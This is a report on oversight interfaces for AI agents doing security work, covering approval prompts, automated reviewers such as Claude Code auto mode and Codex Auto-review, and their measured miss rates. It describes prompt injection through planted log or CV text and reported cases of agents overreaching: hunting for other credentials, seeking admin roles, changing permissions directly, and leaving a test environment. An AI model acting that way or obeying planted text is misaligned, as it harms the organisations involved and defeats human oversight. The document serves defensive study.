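# Human oversight interfaces for AI agents performing security-sensitive actions

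## What the supervisor of a security agent sees and decides

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and using software tools over many steps. The same model that answers questions in a chatbot can, as an agent, search a company's records, run a command on a server, and use the result to choose its next step. Companies use agents to write software and, increasingly, to defend networks by investigating suspicious logins, installing security updates and testing systems for weaknesses. The operator is the person who supervises an agent and can allow, refuse or stop its actions. Operators work through oversight interfaces, which consist of approval prompts, alerts, logs, and displays of what the agent is allowed to access.

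People disagree about how much the operator should decide personally. Some want a human to approve every consequential action. Others would hand routine approvals to a second model, or settle limits and plans before the agent starts. All of these arrangements leave some decisions to a person, who has to make them from what the screen shows.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six national cyber security agencies, describes an agent as a language model joined to tools, outside data sources, memory and planning software. Such systems are meant to run without continuous human intervention, so operators mostly do not watch the work as it happens. They see the agent's requests when it pauses for input, and as much of the logs as they have time to read.

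### Tool calls and security-sensitive actions

A tool call is one operation that an agent asks software to perform, such as reading an email or deleting a file. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how tool calls work in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The application that hosts the agent asks a server for a list of available tools and receives each tool's name, description and inputs. The model then produces a request that names one tool and fills in its inputs. The application forwards the request and returns the result to the model, which chooses its next call.

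Software can control the agent's actions in this loop by intervening between the model's request and its execution. It can forward the call, block it, or show an approval prompt, a screen that pauses the agent and asks the operator to allow or refuse the action. However, as Yan points out, no central authority checks that a tool's name and description fully describe its effects, so an operator who reads them carefully may still not know what will happen.

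Most tool calls are harmless. The security-sensitive ones differ in how far the damage can spread:

- Changing access rights settles who can do what from then on, possibly including the agent itself.
- Isolating a machine means cutting it off from the network, which stops an intruder and also stops whoever was working on it.
- Reading credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) lets the reader act as their owner.
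- Running a command on a server can do nearly anything that the account behind it can do.
- Scanning a network, that is, probing which machines and services respond, is routine at home and can look like the start of an attack on anyone else's network.

Practitioners already seem to sort actions in roughly this way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Participants were fairly comfortable granting bounded, low-risk access, but drew firmer lines at sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the intended task. Security work tends to cross those lines, because an intrusion is hard to investigate without touching sensitive data or privileged systems.

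The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends requiring human approval before system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. It says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out much of what defenders want them for. Two months later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), writing without its partners, called agents a potential force multiplier for cyber defenders, provided that organisations start with lower-risk uses and expand gradually.

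### The suspicious login

In a hypothetical case, a company's security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches its systems for attacks and responds to them, receives an alert at two in the morning. Someone has logged in to an accountant's account from a country the accountant has never visited. The operator on shift asks an agent to investigate and sets its scope, meaning the systems, data, actions and period it is authorised to work with. The agent may read the login records and the activity log of the accountant's laptop for the past week, but it may not change anything.

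The agent works through the log. One entry contains text that the intruder planted, worded as an instruction to whatever reads it. A few steps later, the operator sees a request on screen. The agent is asking for administrator access to the system that manages every employee's account, saying it needs this to finish the investigation.

Attackers need no special access to plant the text. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, observe that attackers write many of the fields in a security log, such as the username they try or the web address they request, and that the defender's systems record these by design. Pandey and Bhujang studied models that only read logs and give advice. *LogJack* (2026) covers agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems. These agents often have tools for running commands, so a sentence in a log can lead the agent to act.

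The interface matters at three points in this story, and the first is the alert. If software notices the planted text, a manipulation alert can tell the operator that someone may be trying to steer the agent. The interface's designers decide whether the operator gets this alert. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a filter that scans incoming content for such text. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the filter adds its warning to the material the model works from, so the agent receives the warning but the operator may never learn of it.

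The interface then has to show the operator what access the agent has now (read-only, to one laptop's log), what the grant would add (the power to alter every account in the company), and how long the grant would last.

The last point is the request for scope expansion, meaning a grant of access or authority beyond what the agent had when it started. Both the wording of the request and the available responses matter. An operator might want to refuse administrator access but let the investigation continue, or might conclude that the whole line of inquiry is wrong. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between these two refusals, which a plain "deny" button merges.

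### Manipulated agents and overreaching agents

In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content an agent reads, aiming to divert the agent from its task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that instruction even though the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system.

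The post contrasts this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent that attack because database engines handle commands and data differently, so software can keep the two separate. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Training and filters can make planted instructions less likely to work, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

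On this view, a model is an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program with broad permissions that someone with fewer permissions manipulates into acting for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security updates and has broad permission to write files. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

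David C passes on a simple rule from an online discussion, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the suspicious login example, the agent has just read text from an intruder, so giving it administrator privileges at that point would be especially risky. But nearly every useful security log contains text from outsiders, so a SOC that followed the rule strictly could let its agents do little more than read and report.

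No attacker is necessary for an agent to go too far. Overreach is an action beyond what the assigned task called for, whether or not an attacker caused it. Yan studied the kind that begins with the agent, and contrasts it with AgentDojo, an earlier test suite in which an outside attacker introduces the extra actions. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- It is overeager and takes initiative the user would not have approved. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching for other credentials it might use.
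- It makes an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy.
- Someone has hijacked it by prompt injection.
- The model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another of Anthropic's internal cases, which closely resembles the invented one. An agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, with no attacker involved. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate reported a more serious case, in which OpenAI's models, running with their usual safeguards off, left their test environment and entered another company's systems to complete the task OpenAI had set them.

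A request for administrator access can look the same on the operator's screen whatever prompted it. The agent may be following the planted text, or it may have overreached without being influenced by that text. The request may even be reasonable, since an intruder with one account often tries others and the agent might need wider access to follow. Anthropic holds that the defence is to block a dangerous action whatever its cause. That is right for the single action, but what the operator should do next depends on the cause. If the agent overreached, the operator can tighten the scope or reword the task and carry on. If the agent was manipulated, an attacker is at work, and the operator has to doubt everything the agent has concluded since it read the planted text, including any finding that the login was harmless.

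### Catches, misses and false alarms

Refusing a harmful or forbidden action is a catch, approving one is a miss, and refusing a proper action is a false alarm. The reviewer can be a person or an automated reviewer, a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks actions in a person's place. Anthropic uses the statistical terms false-negative rate, for the fraction of dangerous actions that get through, and false-positive rate, for the fraction of benign actions that the reviewer blocks.

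Studies of human reviewers can conveniently use two approval rates. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that reviewers approve, or misses / (misses + catches). The legitimate approval rate is the share of proper proposals they approve, which equals one minus the false-alarm rate. Each rate is of little use without the other. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous. An operator who approves everything is right 99 per cent of the time but has an unsafe approval rate of 100 per cent. Refusing everything would reduce that rate to zero, but it would also block all 990 legitimate requests.

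The same terms apply to manipulation alerts, which can miss planted text or fire on a harmless log entry that reads like an instruction.

### The design space of approval prompts

Products differ a good deal in how they ask for human approval. The broadest comparison is *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, May 2026), which surveys 21 production systems as of April 2026 and finds that 15 pause for approval at least some of the time. It draws on public documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports, so it could not count mechanisms that vendors do not make public. It also predates August 14, 2026, when Anthropic began making automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, so the Claude Code default it describes is now the manual mode.

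Wang and colleagues classify approval prompts along six dimensions: what the operator approves, at what granularity, what triggers the prompt, which answers the operator can give, how the product reduces fatigue, and how much it shows.

Supervisors are most often asked to approve a single command or call. Claude Code in its manual mode and Manus, a general-purpose agent, ask about commands one by one. Some prompts instead cover a change to a file, a group of related operations or a whole plan. Devin, a software-engineering agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, have prompts specifically for expanding permissions, like the one the operator faces in the login case.

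Granularity is how much one answer from the operator covers. An answer can cover one command, every use of a given tool, a plan, or an entire session. With coarser answers, the operator is interrupted less often but decides on actions they have not yet seen.

Products vary more in what triggers a request for approval. A product may ask about every action, or only about those that match a list of dangerous patterns or a rule the user has written. Codex runs the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and asks when an action would reach outside it. Microsoft's Agent Framework can have the agent escalate to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold. This seems to conflict with the agencies' advice not to leave this decision to the agent, and it would help little in the login case, because a manipulated agent may still be confident.

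At minimum, the operator can allow or deny an action. The most common type of interface in production can also remember a decision, usually through an "always allow" button that creates a standing rule for later actions of the same kind. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the operator edit an action before approving it, so an operator could change a request for administrator access into a read-only grant. Devin lets the operator add comments to an approval.

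Remembering approvals is also the most common remedy for approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many similar prompts. Wang and colleagues note that one programming task in Claude Code could trigger dozens of prompts. They regard "always allow" as the remedy with the worst long-term security, because each click expands what the agent may do without asking and few products let users narrow those permissions again. Sandboxes are better in this respect. The survey cites a figure from Anthropic that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent, though the protection then depends on how well the sandbox is configured.

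Their preferred remedy is to estimate the risk of each action and ask only about the risky ones. By their count, no production system does this, but that depends on a strict reading. They also list Cursor, an AI code editor, among products that prompt the user above a risk threshold, and they describe Codex as approximating the approach.

The last dimension is how much the prompt shows. Some prompts in ChatGPT and Manus ask for permission with no context. Claude Code shows the raw command, which helps an operator who can read it, and presents file edits as a line-by-line comparison of old and new. Gemini CLI explains the risk when it asks for wider permissions. Cursor's administrator settings and GitHub Copilot's agent mode start with a summary that the operator can expand.

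Wang and colleagues found that interfaces show the most when an operator is approving a plan or a file change, which are the rarer kinds of approval, and the least in the everyday prompt about a single command. None of the types of display they describe centres on what the agent read just before asking. In the login case, the agent had just read the planted log entry, and an operator who saw that entry next to the request would have good reason to refuse.

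## The case for human approval of each consequential action

The most direct way to keep the agent in the login case from taking over the account system is to require a named person to approve each consequential action before the agent takes it. An action is consequential if it is hard to reverse or affects people outside the task. Under this approach, an agent may still read and analyse on its own.

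One argument for human approval is that the operator may have relevant information that the agent lacks. For example, the operator may know that the accountant is at a conference in the country the login came from, or that payroll runs in an hour and needs the laptop the agent proposes to isolate. Little of this is in any log, and the agent could ask about it only if something indicated that the question mattered.

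Someone must also be accountable for actions that cannot be undone. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a gym class. Without any person deciding to do so, the agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him, and it could not restore it. An approval prompt would have required the man to refuse the cancellation or accept responsibility for it. Organisations are in a similar position. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, told financial institutions in October 2026 that they remain accountable for the AI in their services even when another company built it.

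The remaining argument is that no technical defence is complete. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and agents also go wrong without an attacker. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 safety-evaluation runs by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the same SC Media commentary. A person can catch some of what the software lets through, but only if the two tend to fail on different cases. An operator who sees only the agent's account of its request may be misled by whatever misled the agent.

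### What regulators ask for

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners comes close to this view, since it lists actions that should always wait for a person's approval. Financial regulators mostly support a looser version, in which firms decide which actions need approval according to risk. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a non-binding draft. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reported that the draft would have firms require human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size. The final version of October 15 recommends clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms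 treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The requirement takes effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. It takes effect on August 2, 2028 for Annex I, which covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

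The law leaves the form of oversight fairly open. Article 14 requires measures commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A provider might meet these requirements with a good dashboard and a stop button, without any approval prompts.

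Article 14 requires approval of individual decisions only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on camera. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. A company's log-reading agent may fall outside the high-risk class, in which case none of these duties apply to it.

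Singapore's guidance only partly supports this view. In October 2026, MAS issued AI risk guidelines that include human oversight among the controls firms should apply in proportion to risk. The guidelines take effect in stages in October 2027 and October 2028. MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*.

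In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and a group of financial firms published a framework for AI agents called SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime). It puts a checkpoint between every agent decision and its execution, so nothing runs until the system has declared, authorised and assessed it. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and does not indicate what future guidance will contain.

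SAFR places a checkpoint on every action, but the checks are largely automatic. According to Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, the framework's premise is that agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene in practice. Fintech News Singapore notes that the framework also sets out how firms can trigger human review, so people still see some of the actions. SAFR is therefore closer to automated review, with people handling the exceptions, than to human approval of every action.

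### How a sound approval works

An approval prompt offers no protection if the agent can change the action after the operator approves it. Some finance departments therefore hold approvals outside the agent and tie each one to an exact amount, recipient and account, according to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break*. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes an employee who asks an assistant for permission to view a customer dashboard. The employee confirms the request, and a designated approver then decides whether to grant it.

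Vuppala's example and similar designs suggest the following sequence:

1. Execution pauses. The agent can propose the action but has no means of carrying it out alone. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation for developers, describes a pause that can last for months without keeping the agent running.
2. A trusted component, separate from the agent, records the exact action and its arguments (the inputs to the tool call). Emily's record names the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. It uses system identifiers, since display names can change.
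3. The operator decides on the basis of that record. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, would have the screen show the target system, the exact change, the affected records and the consequences. The operator should also be able to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority.
4. The system binds the approval to the recorded arguments. When a request arrives for execution, the receiving system compares it with the record and accepts a match once. If a connection fails and the agent sends the identical request again, it gets back the original tracking number and no second request.
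5. Any material change cancels the approval. Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves a purchase of machinery. Two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different shipping address, and it has to ask again.
6. An unanswered request counts as refused. Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after a day. In another example, the request fails if nobody has answered within seven days.
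7. The record expires. An approval that nobody uses should lapse, and Tsipursky suggests that permission for a narrow action might last five minutes.

In Vuppala's design, a separate service then makes the change, using the details in the approved record and ignoring anything the agent reports. It also checks that Emily still works on that customer's account and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. The comparison at execution matters because, when people supervised commercial agents, what they saw sometimes differed from what ran (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025, *When Should Users Check?*).

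Vuppala kept the agent away from the permission system because an earlier assistant had tried to change a permission directly instead of filing the request it was built to file. A tester had mentioned to it that the dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. In the new design, the same attempt fails because the agent never holds the necessary credential.

Refusing unanswered requests assumes that doing nothing is safe. This is true of the request for administrator access, but not of a request to isolate a laptop that an intruder is using, where every minute of waiting helps the intruder. For urgent containment, a SOC would need a timeout of minutes instead of seven days, and a second person on call.

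Binding an approval to an exact action is useful only to the extent that the action is narrow. Approving one request to view one dashboard settles nearly everything that will follow. Granting the agent administrator access is also one exact action, and software can match it perfectly against the record, but the operator has approved the access without a description of how the agent will use it. Under a strict reading of this view, the agent would never receive the administrator role and would have to request approval for each change separately.

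### What a passkey or face scan proves

Some companies want to strengthen approvals with an identity check. Tsipursky notes that Oracle has announced plans to let sensitive agent operations require biometric verification by an authorised employee. A passkey, a credential that a person unlocks on their own device, can serve the same purpose.

Vuppala points out that an approval record is worthless if the agent can press its own approve button. For riskier requests, Vuppala therefore recommends requiring something the agent cannot produce, such as a passkey tap or a face scan that tests for a live person. A successful check is good evidence that a particular person was present and responded.

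However, a biometric check does not show what the approver read or understood. It gives the same result whether an operator studies a request for ten minutes or taps the sensor without reading it. In Tsipursky's purchasing example, the employee's face is the same before and after the order changes. Tsipursky therefore wants the approval record to include the version of the transaction shown on the screen, along with the agent, its scope, the person and the decision.

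Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* makes a similar point about a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may know that someone made a decision but be unable to reconstruct what the clinician saw.

Even a perfect record of the screen shows only what the operator could have understood, so a test is needed to find out whether people understand what they see. Tsipursky proposes a simulation in which an agent presents a convincing purchase request and then changes an important term, and the organisation measures how many employees notice.

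### How often an agent should stop and ask

Zhou and colleagues treat the choice of when to ask the user for approval as a scheduling problem. An early mistake can spoil all the later work if the user checks only at the end, but checking every step may take longer than doing the task by hand.

Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and editing an image. Seven of the eight were unhappy with checking only at the end. Most looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers call these stages confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo.

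The model puts a time on each stage. Suppose a task has $N$ steps, the user has verified everything up to step $i$, and the next check comes at step $j$. The expected time to finish the task correctly is

$$T[i,j] = c_j + P_{ij}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_{im}\left(\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} d_k + f_m + \sum_{k=m}^{j} r_k + V(m-1)\right)$$

Here $c_j$ is the time to confirm the result at step $j$, $d_k$ the time to inspect step $k$, $f_m$ the time to explain the fix, and $r_k$ the time the agent needs to redo step $k$. If step $k$ succeeds with probability $p_k$, then $P_{ij} = p_{i+1} \cdots p_j$ is the chance that every step since the last check was correct. $Q_{im} = p_{i+1} \cdots p_{m-1}(1-p_m)$ is the chance that the first mistake came at step $m$. $V(i)$ is the smallest value of $T[i,k]$ over all possible next checks $k$, and $V(N) = 0$.

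Each confirmation takes the user's time. If all is well, the task continues from step $j$. If not, the user also spends time finding the mistake, explaining it and waiting for the repair, and the task resumes from the last correct step. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and picks the best next check for each starting point.

A two-step task shows how the fastest checking schedule depends on how often steps succeed. Suppose a confirmation takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing a step takes 10 seconds, ignoring the time to explain the fix. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the expected time is 16.5 seconds with one check at the end and 25.1 seconds with a check after each step. At 50 per cent, checking each step is slightly faster, at 66 seconds compared with 67.5. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated 16-step task.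 The best schedule had checks at nearly every step when steps succeeded 70 per cent of the time or less, and a single check at the end when they succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

In a later test of the schedule, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the agent's success rate per step was 87.5 to 93 per cent, so it would complete a whole task without error only about a third of the time. Compared with checking only at the end, the schedule cut the average time by 13.5 per cent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it.

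The benefit depended heavily on where the error was. Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29 per cent when the error came early and about 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 per cent when the error came late. No participant had to confirm every step, so the experiment supports some checks over none but does not test strict step-by-step approval on people. In simulations with the same parameters, very frequent checking was slower than the model's schedule.

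These results are encouraging for ordinary office work but transfer poorly to security. In the model, the only loss is time, and redoing a step repairs any mistake. Deleted logs and leaked passwords are different, because repeating the step will not bring back the logs or make the password secret again. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks on high-stakes actions to future work.

Under the model, agents also face fewer checks as they become more reliable. An agent that got 99 per cent of its steps right might be checked only once, at the end of the investigation, long after it had received administrator access. Past accuracy is a weak guide to how an agent will perform when an attacker chooses what it reads.

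A simple rule that includes harm would have the agent ask whenever

$$q \times h \times L > c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the action is harmful, $h$ the chance that the operator would refuse a harmful one, $L$ the loss if it went ahead, and $c$ the cost of the interruption. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and operators refuse half of the harmful ones. An interruption that costs \$1 is then worthwhile if the loss would exceed \$2,000, leaving aside proper requests that the operator refuses by mistake. An hour of an intruder's access to every employee's account would cost most companies far more than that. On this rule, a highly reliable agent should still stop before a sufficiently damaging action.

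### Which actions should prompt

The rule treats $h$ as fixed, but the main objection to frequent approval requests is that approval fatigue lowers $h$, so extra prompts can make the important ones less effective. Frequent approval is also expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a field chief technology officer at the software company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of a banking customer-service agent's variable running costs, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for model usage. Pan works for a technology vendor, and the figures will differ for other uses.

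The usual reply is that only consequential actions should require approval. Pan takes a similar position and would decide which actions need it by their effect on customers, the value at risk, the uncertainty and whether they can be reversed. A large transfer to a new counterparty might need a person's approval, while assembling documents within tight permissions might not. In the login case, the agent could read another day of the same laptop's log without a prompt once the operator had included it in the scope. It would have to wait for approval before isolating the laptop or changing anyone's access rights.

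This reply answers much of the objection, but it depends on someone correctly sorting the actions beforehand. The same tool call can be trivial or serious depending on its arguments. For example, cancelling a gym booking is minor unless the booking belongs to someone else. People can also misjudge which actions are minor. Many participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues saw the shopping task as trivial and expected few checks, although agents often failed at it.

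Deciding which actions need human approval is even harder in security work, because so many of them are consequential. During a real intrusion, the operator could get dozens of approval requests in one night, even if the list of actions that require approval is well chosen.

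## The case for automated review, with people handling exceptions

Supporters of automated review want to spare the operator most approval requests. A second model checks the agent's routine actions, lets the safe ones run and blocks the rest. A person gets involved only when the agent cannot find an acceptable way forward.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of approval prompts, and in its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automated reviewer did. Many users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. Without an automated reviewer, these users' commands would probably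 run unreviewed.

### One action through auto mode

Suppose the agent in the login case runs in Claude Code's auto mode. It reads the planted log entry and, instead of asking, issues a command that would give its own account the administrator role. Anthropic's documentation describes the order in which Claude Code checks such a command.

Claude Code first applies the operator's standing rules. A "never" rule blocks the command, an "ask" rule produces an approval prompt, and an "allow" rule lets it run. In auto mode, however, Claude Code sets aside any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because it would let the riskiest commands skip review. Most file reads and most edits inside the project folder then proceed without review. Nearly everything else goes to the automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

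The classifier works in two stages, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the command, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. The classifier receives the operator's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore cannot argue for its command, and the planted text never reaches the classifier. However, the classifier also cannot check where the agent got a particular name or number. The decision here should be easy, because the operator asked for a read-only investigation and the default rules block grants of access rights.

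Claude Code blocks the command, gives the agent a reason, and instructs it to find a safer path without working around the block. The agent might return to the log or ask the operator a question. The operator gets a notification and can let the agent retry from a list of recent denials. To clear the block by telling the agent it may proceed, the operator has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, because general permission to change permissions is not enough. That approval normally covers one action.

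After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to approval prompts. Users cannot change these thresholds. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action.

This fallback suits programming better than security. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, which is a reasonable guess when an agent keeps failing to upload a file. When an agent has just read text from an intruder, three blocked attempts to gain access could also mean that the text is influencing the agent. In most sessions the only reason given for a block is the name of the matching rule, so the operator learns what kind of action the agent tried but not why.

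### What the classifier never approves

Anthropic distinguishes blocking rules that users can override from absolute ones, which its configuration guide calls "hard deny" rules. The built-in hard deny rule blocks data exfiltration, meaning sending code, secrets or other private data somewhere they should not go. Users cannot override it by giving approval in the conversation, so anyone who wants the transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard deny rules.

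Most other blocks are "soft", meaning that a sufficiently specific request from the user can clear them. They cover actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage and changes to live production systems. For example, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the history stored in a project's code repository unless the user asks for exactly that.

How well these rules work depends on the classifier's information. An upload that is routine when it goes to a team's private repository can be a leak if it goes to a public one, so Anthropic had the classifier check whether a destination is public, private or trusted. By default it trusts only the project folder and the remote repositories already attached to it. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code also checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

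The classifier still has gaps. It assumes a repository is private unless its name, its host or something in the conversation indicates otherwise. It also treats a limit the operator sets in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've checked", as a reason to block. But the limit is lost if Claude Code drops that message when shortening a long conversation, so a "never" rule is the dependable way to set one.

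### Auto mode's record

The March post reports both false alarms and misses. On 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases of overreach, which employees had refused at the time or someone had flagged later, and 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The first stage alone missed only 6.6 per cent of the real cases but would have blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

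If those rates held for the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, the classifier would let through about two dangerous requests and wrongly block about four legitimate ones. That is much better than approving everything. However, 52 cases is a small sample, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for instance by treating a vague request to tidy up as permission for a destructive step.

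Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which the British AI safety company tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, and Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The retest on unseen attacks is good evidence that the improvement was general, but the figures come from Anthropic, as Apollo's own account gives no rates.

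Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from another company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The result is little evidence of how well the reviewer works, because even with permission checks off, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09 per cent of the time.

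The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about review. Attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Codex's automated reviewer on, although the Codex sandbox may account for part of the difference. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and tested both products through its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards built into the companies' connections. The test therefore does not show how well either reviewer would handle an attacker who adapts to it, or one who writes to a company's logs.

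Anthropic's evidence from real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, limited to accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

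Nobody assigned these users to a mode at random. Anthropic advises people to review risky production changes by hand, so manual sessions may contain more dangerous work. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions only. If each mode produced ten seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.5 per cent. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it cannot show that auto mode caused the difference.

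### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released its own automated reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. It reviews actions that would go beyond the limits of the sandbox in which Codex runs the agent. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the default settings let the agent edit project files and read widely on the machine, but give it no network access. Actions within those limits run without review. In the login case, a command to the company's account system would need network access, so it would go to the reviewer.

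OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation stresses that the feature changes who answers a request but not the sandbox's limits. The reviewer is an agent with one narrow job. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it receives relevant tool outputs and the messages the main agent has shown the user, and it can run read-only checks. It does not receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. The extra material helps it judge whether an action makes sense, but could also expose it to text planted in a log.

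If the reviewer refuses, the agent must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer can still refuse it if the organisation's policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the savings with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280, and the automated reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. The agent found another way in four of the seven cases the reviewer refused, so a person faced three prompts instead of 720.

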